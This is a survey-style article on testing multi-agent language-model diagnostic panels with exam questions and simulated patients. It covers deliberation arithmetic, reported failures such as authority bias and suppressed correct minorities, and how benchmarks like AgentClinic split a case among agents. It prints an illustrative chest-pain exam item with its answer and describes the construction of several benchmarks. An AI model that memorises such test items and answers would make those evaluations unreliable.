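# Exam questions and simulated patients as tests of multi-agent diagnostic systems

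## Written exam questions, simulated consultations and diagnostic panels

A multi-agent diagnostic system is a group of language-model agents that work together to diagnose one patient. A language model is a program that has learned to write text by training on very large amounts of it. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and some way to act, such as asking another program a question. Researchers have built these systems since about 2023, usually modeling them on a hospital team whose specialists discuss a hard case. Most of the evidence on whether this discussion helps comes from written exam questions. A smaller body of work studies a rather different task, in which the system must question a simulated patient and order tests before it names a disease.

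### One case in two forms

The usual source of exam questions is MedQA, a dataset of questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024), in *AgentClinic*, took a sample of the US questions and rebuilt each one as a case file for a consultation. One of the files they print concerns a man with chest pain. Turned back into exam form, with the wording and the answer options supplied for illustration, it would look like this:

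> A 45-year-old man has tightness across the chest and shortness of breath, which came on suddenly during a walk with his dog. Sitting down helps a little. He has hypertension and hyperlipidemia and has smoked for 20 years. He has no cough, fever or leg swelling. His heart rate is 102 beats per minute and his blood pressure 145/90 mmHg. The lungs are clear, with no rub. Electrocardiogram, chest X-ray and troponin are normal. D-dimer is elevated. Which diagnosis is most likely?
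>
> (A) Myocardial infarction
> (B) Acute pericarditis
> (C) Pulmonary embolism
> (D) Pneumothorax

The answer is C, a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in an artery of the lung. A test-taker can reach it mostly by elimination. Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin, so a normal troponin value and a normal electrocardiogram count against a heart attack. A collapsed lung would usually show on the X-ray. Pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, is the tempting wrong answer because its pain often eases when the patient sits up, but it tends to cause an abnormal electrocardiogram or a rubbing sound in the chest. That leaves the embolism, which fits the raised level of D-dimer, a by-product of dissolving clots.

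A written case, or vignette, is a summary that gives a patient's history, findings and test results all at once. An exam question is a written case followed by a question and a short list of answers.

In the simulated consultation, the diagnosing model starts with a single line: "Evaluate and diagnose the patient presenting with chest pain and shortness of breath." This line omits the patient's age and sex. Other agents have the remaining facts and provide them only when asked.

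| Fact in the written question | What the doctor must do to learn it |
|---|---|
| Sudden onset on a walk, some relief on sitting | Ask the patient how the pain began and what eases it |
| Smoking, high blood pressure, high blood fats | Ask about habits, past illnesses and medicines |
| No cough, fever or leg swelling | Ask about each |
| Heart rate, blood pressure, clear lungs | Request vital signs and a chest examination |
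| Normal electrocardiogram, X-ray and troponin | Order these tests |
| Raised D-dimer | Think of a clot, then order the test |

The case file also includes a CT scan of the lung arteries that shows the clot. A question writer would leave the scan out because it gives away the answer. The doctor in the consultation can see it only if they suspect an embolism strongly enough to order it.

A test of this kind is a simulated consultation. One language model, the simulated patient, receives the history and answers questions as the man would. Another, the results agent (called the measurement agent in AgentClinic), returns examination and test results on request. When the doctor commits to a diagnosis, a language model acting as judge decides whether it matches the reference diagnosis. The doctor normally gives a free response, with no list of options to choose from.

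Tests differ in how much they tell the doctor agent at the start. In *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026), the agent opens by asking what brings the patient in, and has to find out even age and sex for itself. In *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), it receives a one-sentence referral with age, sex and complaint. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), begins with two or three sentences. One opening describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with fever and respiratory failure, and already includes shadows on his lung imaging and a high proportion of red cells in his blood. These findings come from tests ordered before the consultation began, so the difference between the two kinds of test is partly one of degree.

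### What the question writer has already done

The writer of an exam question selects the relevant facts, orders the tests, puts the findings into medical language, narrows the possible answers and decides when the evidence is sufficient, all of which a clinician has to do when seeing a real patient.

Exam writers choose which absent symptoms to mention as well as which present ones. The chest-pain question includes "no leg swelling" because a swollen leg would suggest a clot there. A real patient is unlikely to mention a leg that feels fine. Ravenda and colleagues stress that patients rarely volunteer the findings that separate one disease from another, so a clinician has to draw them out. For the same reason, they instruct their simulated patient to answer only what the doctor asks. If it recited its whole file after the first open question, the consultation would become a written case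 again.

The choice of tests in a written question is also a clue. A test-taker who sees a D-dimer result can infer that somebody suspected a clot, whereas in a simulated consultation the test-taker has to think of a clot before ordering the D-dimer.

Exam-style cases also often contain "medical terminology or buzzwords that simplify the diagnostic process", according to Shreya Johri in Harvard Medical School's account of CRAFT-MD, an early test of models in conversation with simulated patients. Johri was a co-first author of the study. *MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) includes an exam question about an infant with a "high-pitched holosystolic murmur" at the lower left edge of the breastbone, which a trained reader would almost immediately recognize as a sign of a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. The baby's parents could report only that she coughs, tires and struggles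 to breathe while feeding.

The effect of the answer list is easier to measure, because researchers can remove the list without changing the case. Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 218 text-only neurosurgery board questions in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 89.0% with the options and 78.4% without them. The options raise scores partly by ruling out some mistakes. Schmidgall and colleagues withheld the published options in consultations based on 120 image-based case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and about 40% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses were diseases not on the list.

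Finally, the writer of a written case decides how much information is enough, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to make that judgement and may stop asking questions too early or too late. Premature closure means committing to a diagnosis before gathering enough evidence. Anchoring is a related error, in which the doctor holds to an early hypothesis and seeks or interprets later evidence in its favour. Nori and colleagues argue that one-turn multiple-choice tests can hide both errors, along with indiscriminate test ordering. Designers also have to choose a stopping rule. The doctor agent of Sanghvi and colleagues ends the consultation once it reports 95% confidence in a diagnosis, or after 20 turns.

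Written questions are still useful tests. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) describes them as testing mainly interpretation and recall, while a consultation also tests gathering information, setting priorities, steering the conversation and knowing when to stop. Interpretation is part of clinical work, and a written case gives every model the same evidence, which makes the models easier to compare fairly. A written case can also serve as a control. Ravenda and colleagues pair each of their 1,000 consultations with a full-information condition, in which the model receives the complete case at the start. This lets them compare a wrong answer in the consultation with the same model's answer when it has all the information.

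### The written paper and the practical exam

Medical educators have long tested these two kinds of competence with separate exams. The written papers of the US licensing exam test knowledge and its application. In the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a circuit of stations. At each station, an actor trained to present a particular condition, or sometimes a mannequin, stands in for the patient, and an observer scores the candidate using a checklist or a global rating.

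Builders of simulated consultations openly borrow from the OSCE. Schmidgall and colleagues lay out their case files on an OSCE template, Ravenda and colleagues give their simulated patient an OSCE-style script, and *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* proposed a family of "Artificial Intelligence Structured Clinical Examinations". But an OSCE observer marks how the candidate talks to and examines the patient, whereas the main reported result of a simulated consultation is usually just the share of correct final diagnoses. Schmidgall and colleagues also cite research in which licensing-exam scores poorly predicted how medical residents performed. That research is a reason to want a practical exam, but it doesn't show whether one with language models in the patient's role predicts performance any better.

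### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

Papers often use the label "multi-agent" without distinguishing diagnostic systems made of several agents from tests made of several agents. AgentClinic has four agents, but only the doctor is under test. The patient, the measurement agent and the judge make up the exam. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* ran the doctor on whichever model was being evaluated and the other three agents on the small model GPT-4o-mini. CRAFT-MD similarly uses one agent as the patient and another as the grader to test a model. In such tests, a single language model usually conducts the consultation and makes the diagnosis alone.

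In MedAgents, MDAgents (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) and MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system that Nori and colleagues built alongside their benchmark, the extra agents form a panel. A panel is several agents, or several roles played by one model, that act together as the doctor. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays all five physicians.

Nori and colleagues use "multi-agent" in two senses in a single paper. They apply it to the benchmark, because it includes a Gatekeeper (which answers history questions and returns test results), a diagnostic agent and a Judge, and they also apply it to the diagnostic agent when that agent is a panel. Sanghvi and colleagues reserve the term for the doctor's side. In their comparison of eleven interactive systems, they do not class VivaBench as multi-agent, because a single model acts as the clinician and asks follow-up questions. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026)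 mapped 557 studies of medical agents in *Agentic AI in medicine*. They found the vocabulary so inconsistent that they chose studies by what each system did, regardless of its label.

One way to tell the two arrangements apart is to ask which agents would remain if a human made the diagnosis. Sangwon and colleagues' "multi-AI agent framework" consists of a simulated patient, a results agent and a diagnosing model. When ten neurosurgery residents took the diagnosing model's place, the other two agents continued in their roles. If a resident replaced the MedAgents panel, no agents would remain.

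The mix-up can make the benefit of extra information look like a benefit of deliberation. In the same study, GPT-4o's free-response accuracy on the text-only questions was 30.3% when it could talk only to the simulated patient, and 61.8% when it could also get examination findings and test results from the results agent. GPT-4o made the diagnosis both times, and the results agent gave it more information but no second opinion.

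### Forms of panel

The simplest panel is a vote, in which several agents answer independently and the most common answer wins. In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, for one or more rounds. In a panel of specialists with a chair, each agent is assigned a field, such as cardiology or radiology, and another agent collects their views and brings them to a decision. When agents divide the labour, one may keep the list of candidate diagnoses while another picks the next test.

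Actual systems mix these. In MedAgents, the specialists write separate analyses, another agent merges them into a report, and the specialists vote on it. Any specialist who votes no proposes changes, and the process repeats until all approve or five rounds have passed. In MDAgents, a moderator first judges how complex the case is and then assigns it to one doctor, a discussing team or a chain of teams. MAI-DxO divides the work among five roles, one of which is to challenge the leading diagnosis. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) also includes a devil's advocate, and its instructions for revising an opinion warn agents not to conform for the sake of consensus, which suggests that its designers expected agents to do so.

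Deliberation is any exchange in which panel members see one another's views before the panel acts or answers. A plain vote therefore involves no deliberation, and neither does self-consistency, which samples one model several times independently and takes the most common answer. Some designs are borderline, such as that of Sanghvi and colleagues. Ten physician agents each propose three diagnoses without reading one another's proposals, and a selector then reads them all and weighs them by how relevant each specialty is to the case.

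Sanghvi and colleagues also point out that MedAgents, MDAgents and several similar panels work on fully observed cases. Every member sees the same information, so discussion can change only how they interpret it. In a consultation, discussion also affects what information the panel collects. Suppose a panel's first guess about the man with chest pain is a heart attack. A member who doubts it might get a D-dimer ordered, and the panel would then find the clot. A panel that agrees too quickly might instead repeat the troponin, ask about a family history of heart disease, and never order the D-dimer that would have corrected its guess.

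A finding that deliberation helps or harms on exam questions may not hold when the panel must also gather the evidence. Some parts of the systems would also have to change. For a MedQA question, MedAgents recruits five specialists to analyse the case and two more to analyse the answer options, but a free-response consultation would have no options for those two to analyse.

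## What deliberation does when the whole case is given

All the agents on a panel see the same information in an exam question, but discussion can still change their answer. One agent may point out a line that another missed, or recall a fact about a disease that another did not. It may also argue another agent out of a correct answer. Whether discussion makes a panel more accurate on written questions depends largely on how often each of these happens.

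### From roles to a final answer

Suppose a panel of three agents receives the earlier chest-pain question. The panel and its answers are invented to show the steps.

The panel first needs roles. In MDAgents, a moderator rates the question's complexity, then a recruiter agent picks specialists to suit. For this question it might pick a cardiologist, a lung specialist and an emergency physician. A role is only a few lines of instructions. In most of these systems one language model plays every role, so the cardiologist and the lung specialist have had the same training. The main reason to have roles is that the instructions may still steer the model towards different parts of what it learned.

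Each agent then answers alone. Suppose the cardiologist picks myocardial infarction because the man smokes and has high blood pressure, while the other two pick pulmonary embolism. A vote on these first answers gives the panel's result without deliberation, so they are worth recording.

The agents then exchange views, and the designs differ most at this step. The agents may read one another's full answers, as in a debate, or only a merged report, as in MedAgents. Kim and colleagues let each agent in a moderate-complexity case choose whether to take part and whom to address, and the system passes messages for a set number of turns. If the agents still disagree after a round, the moderator writes feedback to each of them. A merged report is shorter than a full transcript, but the agent that writes it might leave out the normal troponin result that the cardiologist needs.

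After the exchange, the agents revise their answers. The cardiologist compares its earlier answer with the others', notices that troponin and electrocardiogram are normal, and switches to embolism. But the lung specialist might defer to the cardiologist on chest pain and wrongly switch to infarction. Both agents change their answers after reading a colleague's, and the procedure gives them no way to tell which change is correct.

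Finally, the system has to combine the agents' opinions into one answer. It can take a plain vote, weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence, or have a further agent read the discussion and decide. The last method lets one agent overrule the majority. In an example from Kim and colleagues, based on an image question about a tumour called a myelolipoma, three of five specialist agents chose fibrosis and two chose hemorrhage. The moderator chose hemorrhage, partly because bleeding is a well-documented complication of these tumours.

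MDAgents assigns low-complexity questions to a single agent, so its score on a dataset mixes solo and panel answers and doesn't measure deliberation alone.

### Early gains and an early doubt

Tang et al. (MedAgents, 2023) and Kim et al. (MDAgents, 2024) both reported that their panels beat single models on medical questions. MDAgents came first on seven of ten benchmarks, improving on the best earlier method by up to 4.2%.

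These results are now dated, because Kim and colleagues ran nearly all of their main comparisons on GPT-4, which answered 75.0% of their MedQA questions correctly when asked directly. It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from discussion. GPT-4 alone reached 83.9% when it was given a few worked examples, reasoned step by step and took the most common of several answers. A panel scoring 82% would be seven points above the first figure but about two points below the second. Kim and colleagues also report that group accuracy rose by 11.8% on average when they added both moderator review and external medical knowledge. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of discussion either, because the external knowledge gave the agents new text to read.

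Doubts about debate appeared almost as early as its gains. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked debate on medical questions, and *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) cites it as evidence that debate can do worse than simpler methods. Comparing a panel with a single model at equal computing budget is a separate problem, but arithmetic alone shows some of the difficulty.

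### What a vote adds before any discussion

Suppose that five agents each answer 80% of questions correctly, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one agent is wrong says nothing about the others. The majority is right when at least three of the five are right. The chance of that is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942.

If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time without any discussion. If they share every error, the vote is no more accurate than a single agent, at 80%.

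Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. If half of each agent's errors are on questions that all five get wrong, and the rest are independent, the vote reaches about 89% accuracy. Five copies of one model share their training, so they will tend to make the same factual errors about diseases. Missed details are more likely to differ from one sample to the next, so a vote can remove them.

Most panels both discuss their answers and combine them, so an improvement over a single agent may come entirely from the combining. To measure the effect of discussion, one has to compare the panel's answer after discussion with the answer the same panel would have given before it.

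### The balance of revisions

Let *A* be the panel's accuracy before discussion. Let *c* be the share of its wrong answers that discussion corrects, and *d* the share of its right answers that discussion leads it to abandon. Then

accuracy after discussion = *A* + *c*(1 − *A*) − *dA*.

Discussion helps only if *c*(1 − *A*) is larger than *dA*, or equivalently, if *c/d* is larger than *A*/(1 − *A*). This condition follows from arithmetic and would hold for any panel, human or artificial.

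| Accuracy before discussion | *c/d* must exceed | If the panel abandons 5% of its right answers, it must correct more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% of its wrong answers |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |

If a panel would get 90 of 100 questions right without discussion, discussion can correct at most ten answers and could make any of the other 90 wrong. If it corrects three wrong answers but changes three right answers to wrong ones, the panel's accuracy stays the same. The same habits of discussion that helped a panel of weaker models could therefore hurt a panel of stronger ones.

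The table even overstates how well strong panels do a little, because *c* is unlikely to stay constant as *A* rises. The questions a good model still gets wrong tend to be ones where it lacks the knowledge, and another copy of the model will often lack it too.

### Six panels compared with their own model

The broadest test of this on medical questions is MedAgentAudit, which Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) present in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran six panel designs on six datasets, with four language models for the text questions and four for the image questions. Each combination of design, dataset and model answered 100 questions, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a panel used the same model, which also answered the questions alone.

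MedAgents and MDAgents were two of the panels. In ColaCare, specialists review a draft conclusion and vote on it. The agents in MAC have no specialties and debate until a supervisor finds a consensus. ReConcile also uses general doctors, who read one another's answers and then take a confidence-weighted vote. Most of the agents in HealthcareAgent check a preliminary analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and errors instead of proposing diagnoses.

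Each row below counts 24 comparisons between a panel and its own model, taken from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Single-model accuracy | Panel higher | Equal | Panel lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 81–94% | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 71–79% | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| MedXpertQA (harder exam questions) | 17–66% | 13 | 5 | 6 |
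| PathVQA (pathology images) | 67–83% | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 61–82% | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| SLAKE (radiology images) | 77–93% | 12 | 3 | 9 |

In total, the panels scored higher than the single model 57 times and lower 70 times. Many of these differences amount to only one or two questions in 100 and could be due to chance, so the overall pattern matters more than any single comparison. Where the single model already scored 80% or more, panels raised accuracy in 14 comparisons and lowered it in 34. Below 80%, they raised it in 43 and lowered it in 36. This is roughly what we would expect from the balance of revisions.

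The early systems show the same pattern on MedQA. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 94% alone and 93% with either MedAgents or MDAgents. The much smaller Qwen-3 scored 81% alone, 84% with MedAgents and 80% with MDAgents.

A low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain, though. Gemini-3-Flash scored 66% alone on MedXpertQA, and all six of its panels did better, scoring between 69% and 73%. Qwen-3 scored only 17% alone there, yet three of its panels did worse and only one did better. By the formula, a panel that starts at 17% can break even by correcting wrong answers at only about a fifth of the rate at which it abandons right ones. But if no agent knows the answer, the agents have little to learn from each other. Panels seem to help most on questions that are hard for the model but within its reach.

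Starting accuracy doesn't explain every result. GPT-5.2 scored 77% alone on PubMedQA, and every panel lowered its score, to between 67% and 72%. Gemini-3-Flash started only eight points lower on VQA-RAD, at 69%, and every panel raised its score, in one case by ten points.

### What happened inside the discussions

Zhu and colleagues also looked at how the panels reached their answers. They collected 3,600 discussion logs and had a language model label the errors in 720 of them. Two clinical experts then consolidated the labels into ten kinds of failure. The researchers used Gemini-3-Flash as an auditor to check for these failures at fixed points in all 14,400 cases. They left out failures that a given design could not produce and the MDAgents questions that a single agent answered.

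To test the auditor, the researchers drew 20 flagged and 20 unflagged instances for each failure, and three clinicians judged every instance without seeing the auditor's verdict. The last column below shows how many flags a majority of the clinicians confirmed.

| Failure | Share of audited cases | Flags confirmed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views | 98.42% | 17 |
| A specialist shows no specialist knowledge | 42.73% | 12 |
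| The final decision defers to a role or to style (authority bias) | 28.76% | 13 |
| The assigned specialty does not fit the question | 22.71% | 19 |
| The panel contradicts itself between rounds | 18.53% | 16 |
| An agent misreads or invents a finding | 16.63% | 13 |
| A conflict between agents stays unresolved | 9.33% | 14 |
| The decision ignores contradictions in the reasoning | 5.48% | 17 |
| A wrong majority suppresses a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 |
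| An agent ignores the image or other required input | 4.59% | 17 |

The auditor flags too many failures. Across the 400 instances, it missed only six real failures but raised 48 false alarms, about a quarter of its flags, which the clinicians rejected. The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often about subtler failures such as authority bias. The percentages are therefore rough and probably somewhat high.

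The 98.42% figure also needs care because it counts a case if the auditor finds repetition at any step, even on a MedQA question where all the agents start with the right answer and may have nothing useful to add. Repetition does harm when the first view was wrong. One PubMedQA study compared two ways of guiding a needle into a neck vein. Ultrasound guidance had an advantage in 52 patients and none in the other 188, so the correct answer to the study's question was "maybe". The panel first treated the benefit in the 52 as if it settled the whole question. The reviewing agent then restated the contrast between the two groups without considering what it meant for all the patients together.

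Review can work better than this. In another PubMedQA case, on placing breathing tubes in a helicopter, a reviewer pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes, and questioned whether successful placement was the only thing that mattered. Both objections relied only on evidence in the abstract, which the reviewer had read more carefully.

A discussion can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In a pathology case, an agent began with the correct option but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this misreading, which led the whole panel to agree on a wrong answer.

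Suppression of correct minorities looks rare, at 5.11%, partly because most cases contain no correct minority to suppress. The rate per decision step rose from just under 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in the second and third. In one radiology case, an agent identified enlarged ventricles, but the panel kept two other agents' reading of them as normal.

Authority bias rose more steeply. Zhu and colleagues use the term for decisions that rely on who gave an opinion, or on its length and technical tone, without checking the case. At synthesis steps, an agent merges the panel's opinions. The auditor found authority bias in 35.30% of these steps in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third.

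The later rounds in these figures consist mostly of disputed cases, because panels usually stop once they agree. They also come only from designs that allow several rounds. The figures therefore don't show that another round of discussion doubles the bias in a given case. Differences between designs can't fully explain the rise, because the rate within MedAgents alone rose from 42.4% to 72.1%. Over-flagging can't easily explain it either, unless the auditor over-flags much more in later rounds. But the rise could still reflect the difference between easy and disputed cases, which these figures do not separate from an effect of discussion.

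### Debates that help and debates that hurt

If the balance of revisions matters, the style of discussion should matter too, because some styles put more pressure on agents to abandon correct answers. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this fairly directly by comparing ordinary, collaborative debate among three agents with an adversarial form in which one agent must argue against another.

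On 500 MedQA questions, collaborative debate was more accurate than a direct answer from the same model for all five models tested, by 2.0 to 3.4 points. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.4%. Adversarial debate lowered accuracy for all five, by 3.8 to 16.0 points. With 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of a few points, so no single gain from collaborative debate is very secure, but it is encouraging that all five models improved.

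Collaborative debate also beat self-consistency with five samples on MedQA, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. This is some of the better evidence that agents benefit from reading one another's responses, although the two methods didn't use the same amount of computation. The evidence is weaker on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, where debate beat self-consistency for three models and lost to it for two.

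The poor results of adversarial debate make sense given *d*. When a model's first answer is right about two-thirds of the time or more, an agent told to oppose it will usually be arguing against a correct answer. Li and colleagues suggest that such debate disrupts the reasoning by introducing conflicting logic, especially in weaker models.

They also classified by hand 100 failed debates from across their benchmark, which covers mathematics and general knowledge as well as medicine. In 65% of them, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17%, a correct answer came up in the debate but wasn't selected as the final answer. A better voting rule might fix some of the 17% but would do little for the 65%.

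In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) recorded the quantities in the formula more directly. They took a majority vote on three agents' first answers, let the agents debate for two rounds, and then took a second vote. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models by current standards, and the questions covered common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

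Wynn and colleagues tested ten combinations of agents on three datasets, and debate lowered the panel's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not reliably reduce the harmful switches.

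Discussion did improve some of their panels. A group with one agent on each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on general knowledge, apparently because the weaker models sometimes adopted the stronger one's answer. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on that dataset, so discussion recovered only part of the accuracy lost by including weaker models in the vote. Since few of these questions are medical, the study is better evidence about how agents revise their answers than about how often medical panels fail.

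Newer models give a more favourable result on accuracy. Jang and colleagues tested a specialist panel, a debate and a layered design on three clinical tasks with 200 items each: answering exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in a summary. A multi-agent system beat the same model working alone in 23 of 36 comparisons, and the best score on every task came from a multi-agent system. The gains on the first two tasks were small. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash went from 87.5% to 89.5% on the exam questions, or four more correct answers out of 200.

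Their main interest was hallucination, meaning claims in the written reasoning that contradict the case or medical knowledge, or have no support in them. Hallucination clearly changed in 12 of the 36 comparisons. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread across the other three models. So a panel can answer more questions correctly and still give worse reasons, which matters if a doctor will read them.

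Jang and colleagues then tried to find out why the models differed. Changing the model that wrote the final answer had a large effect, while going from three agents to seven had little. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the final answer for a group running on the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, the share of claims that contradicted the reference on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini working alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the group provided no measurable benefit on this metric.

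They also showed each model its own errors and asked it to rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini cut its factual contradictions by 53%, while Llama-3.2-3B showed no clear improvement on any measure. A panel can help only if its members can use corrections. But this task is easier than a real discussion because the researchers told the models which claims were wrong. In a panel, the agents have to find the errors themselves, relying on other agents that may also be wrong.

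### Agreement on the answer and on the reasons

Agents may choose the same option for incompatible reasons, and a vote would still count this as full agreement. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. Each gives a different account of how the drug works, and the three accounts can't all be true.

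To see how debate affects such reasoning, they compared the written steps of agents that had settled on the same answer. They used one program to detect contradictions between the steps and another to measure how similar the steps were in meaning. On MedThink-Bench, a set of medical questions with expert reasoning attached, one round of debate reduced the contradiction rate from 14.4% to 5.4%. Similarity in meaning also fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.769. On MedQA, contradictions fell too, but the overall alignment of the reasoning after debate was not clearly different from that of agents that had only voted.

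The drop in contradictions depends on how missing questions are counted. After debate, about 15% of questions no longer had two agents giving the same answer, so Wang and Yang had to exclude them. These were probably the harder questions. When they assumed the worst case for the excluded questions, debate produced more contradictions than independent voting.

A stricter format did make the agents' reasoning more similar. Wang and Yang required each agent to state a specific claim, give the medical fact behind it, and say whether it agreed with a particular claim by a colleague. Agents were to change their answers only in response to a better-supported claim or an error in their own reasoning. On MedQA, the similarity of their reasoning rose from 0.835 to 0.912 during debate, though they could all reason alike and still be wrong. The format is promising mainly because it gives agents a reason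 to recheck the case before changing their answers.

### Rereading the same evidence

At most, any of these panels can go back to the case it was given. The agents in Jang and colleagues' experiments could not look anything up, use a tool or interact with a patient, and they consider systems that can do so the natural next step for research. Zhu and colleagues note that their datasets leave out test results that change over time, and that systems that order their own tests may fail in ways the paper's ten categories don't cover.

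On an exam question this restriction is usually harmless, because the question writer has included enough information to identify the answer. If the cardiologist and the lung specialist disagree about the man with chest pain, one of them can point to the raised D-dimer, but neither can order the CT scan that would show the clot.

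## How an exam question becomes a simulated consultation

AgentClinic's file on the man with chest pain includes that CT scan, and the doctor agent can order it because Schmidgall and colleagues split the written question into pieces and assigned each piece to an agent. Builders of other simulated consultations divide their cases differently. How a case is divided can make the diagnosis easier or harder to reach, whatever the doctor agent's skill, and so can distort a comparison between a panel and a single model.

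### The chest-pain case in pieces

GPT-4 sorted the facts of each sampled MedQA question into a structured file, and Schmidgall and colleagues checked every file by hand. This gave them 215 cases.

Each agent receives only its own part of the file, and the doctor's part is just the opening line. The simulated patient's part includes the symptoms it should deny but leaves out the diagnosis, which goes to the judge, called the moderator in AgentClinic.

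The patient is instructed to speak in one to three sentences, to reveal symptoms only when asked, and never to name its disease. The doctor has 20 turns, and its instructions include a running count of them. Each turn is one message from the doctor and one reply, so ordering a test uses a turn, as a question does. The doctor orders tests and announces its diagnosis with fixed phrases that the program can recognize.

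A good doctor could solve this case in six turns. It might first ask how the pain began and hear about the dog walk. It could then order an electrocardiogram and a troponin test, which are both normal, followed by a D-dimer, which is raised. Next it would order the CT scan, and the file gives the result as "Acute segmental pulmonary embolism in the right lower lobe". When the doctor diagnoses a pulmonary embolism, the moderator compares this with the reference diagnosis and answers yes.

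Schmidgall and colleagues kept this construction in the journal version, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. They compared 11 doctor models, up from seven in the preprint, and added three physicians who worked under the same instructions and limits. The physicians averaged 54%, with a reported spread of 28.5 points either way. With only three physicians and such different scores, we can't tell whether physicians do better or worse than the models.

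AgentClinic also includes 200 cases built from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records. Because the doctor in AgentClinic has to arrive at a single diagnosis, the researchers used only patients with one recorded diagnosis. This excluded about 34,000 of the collection's 40,000 patients, who had several.

### Other ways to divide a case

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues give the simulated patient in CRAFT-MD the entire written case and tell it to answer in everyday language. There is no results agent, so the patient also has to report what an examination would find. In one case, a 55-year-old man in intensive care has a blistering rash. A clinician pressing on the blisters would find that they survive a light touch but break under firmer pressure. The doctor agent is told to ask about symptoms, medical history,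 medications and family history, but its instructions don't mention examinations or tests. If it kept closely to this list, it might never learn how the blisters respond to pressure, even though the patient has that information.

In the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), one agent holds everything. Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Their Gatekeeper, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the whole case, including the final diagnosis. Rules devised by physicians limit what it may pass on:

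- It withholds imaging until the doctor orders it.
- If a finding would settle the diagnosis by itself, it reveals that finding only when the doctor requests the exact test.
- It refuses vague requests, such as one for "blood work".
- It does not interpret results or give hints.

The Gatekeeper answers in clinical language, so the doctor does not have to translate a patient's everyday words into medical terms.

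Sanghvi and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach in MeDxBench, the benchmark they built to test MeDxAgent. They collected 4,421 cases from five public datasets, including MedQA and CRAFT-MD. They kept only diagnostic cases that a doctor could solve from text, and deleted explicit mentions of the correct diagnosis from the descriptions. The simulated patient receives only this edited description. It reports test results as well as symptoms, and answers "I don't know" when the description doesn't contain the answer.

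*ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the patient between two agents. One talks to the doctor and has only the information a patient could report. The other holds the complete hospital record, including the diagnosis, and never talks to the doctor. A laboratory agent gets recorded findings from this second agent and passes them on when the doctor orders a test. Before the patient's reply reaches the doctor, a self-check compares it with the case and revises or rejects it if it reveals too much or the record doesn't support it.

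| Test | Cases | Who holds the facts | Reply when the file has no answer | How the diagnosis is marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic | 215 from MedQA, plus other sets | Patient has history, results agent has findings | Normal readings, for tests | A model answers yes or no |
| CRAFT-MD | 2,000, mostly from MedQA | Patient has the whole written case | No special reply in the basic instruction | A model answers yes or no |
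| SDBench | 304 from a medical journal | Gatekeeper has everything, including the diagnosis | An invented result that fits the case | A model applies a five-point scale |
| MeDxBench | 4,421 from public datasets | Patient has the case without the diagnosis | "I don't know" | A model applies rules on synonyms and subtypes |
| ClinVerse | 150,000 from hospital records | Patient has what he could report, a separate agent has the full record | A result predicted by a trained model, for tests | Fixed rules compare diagnosis codes |

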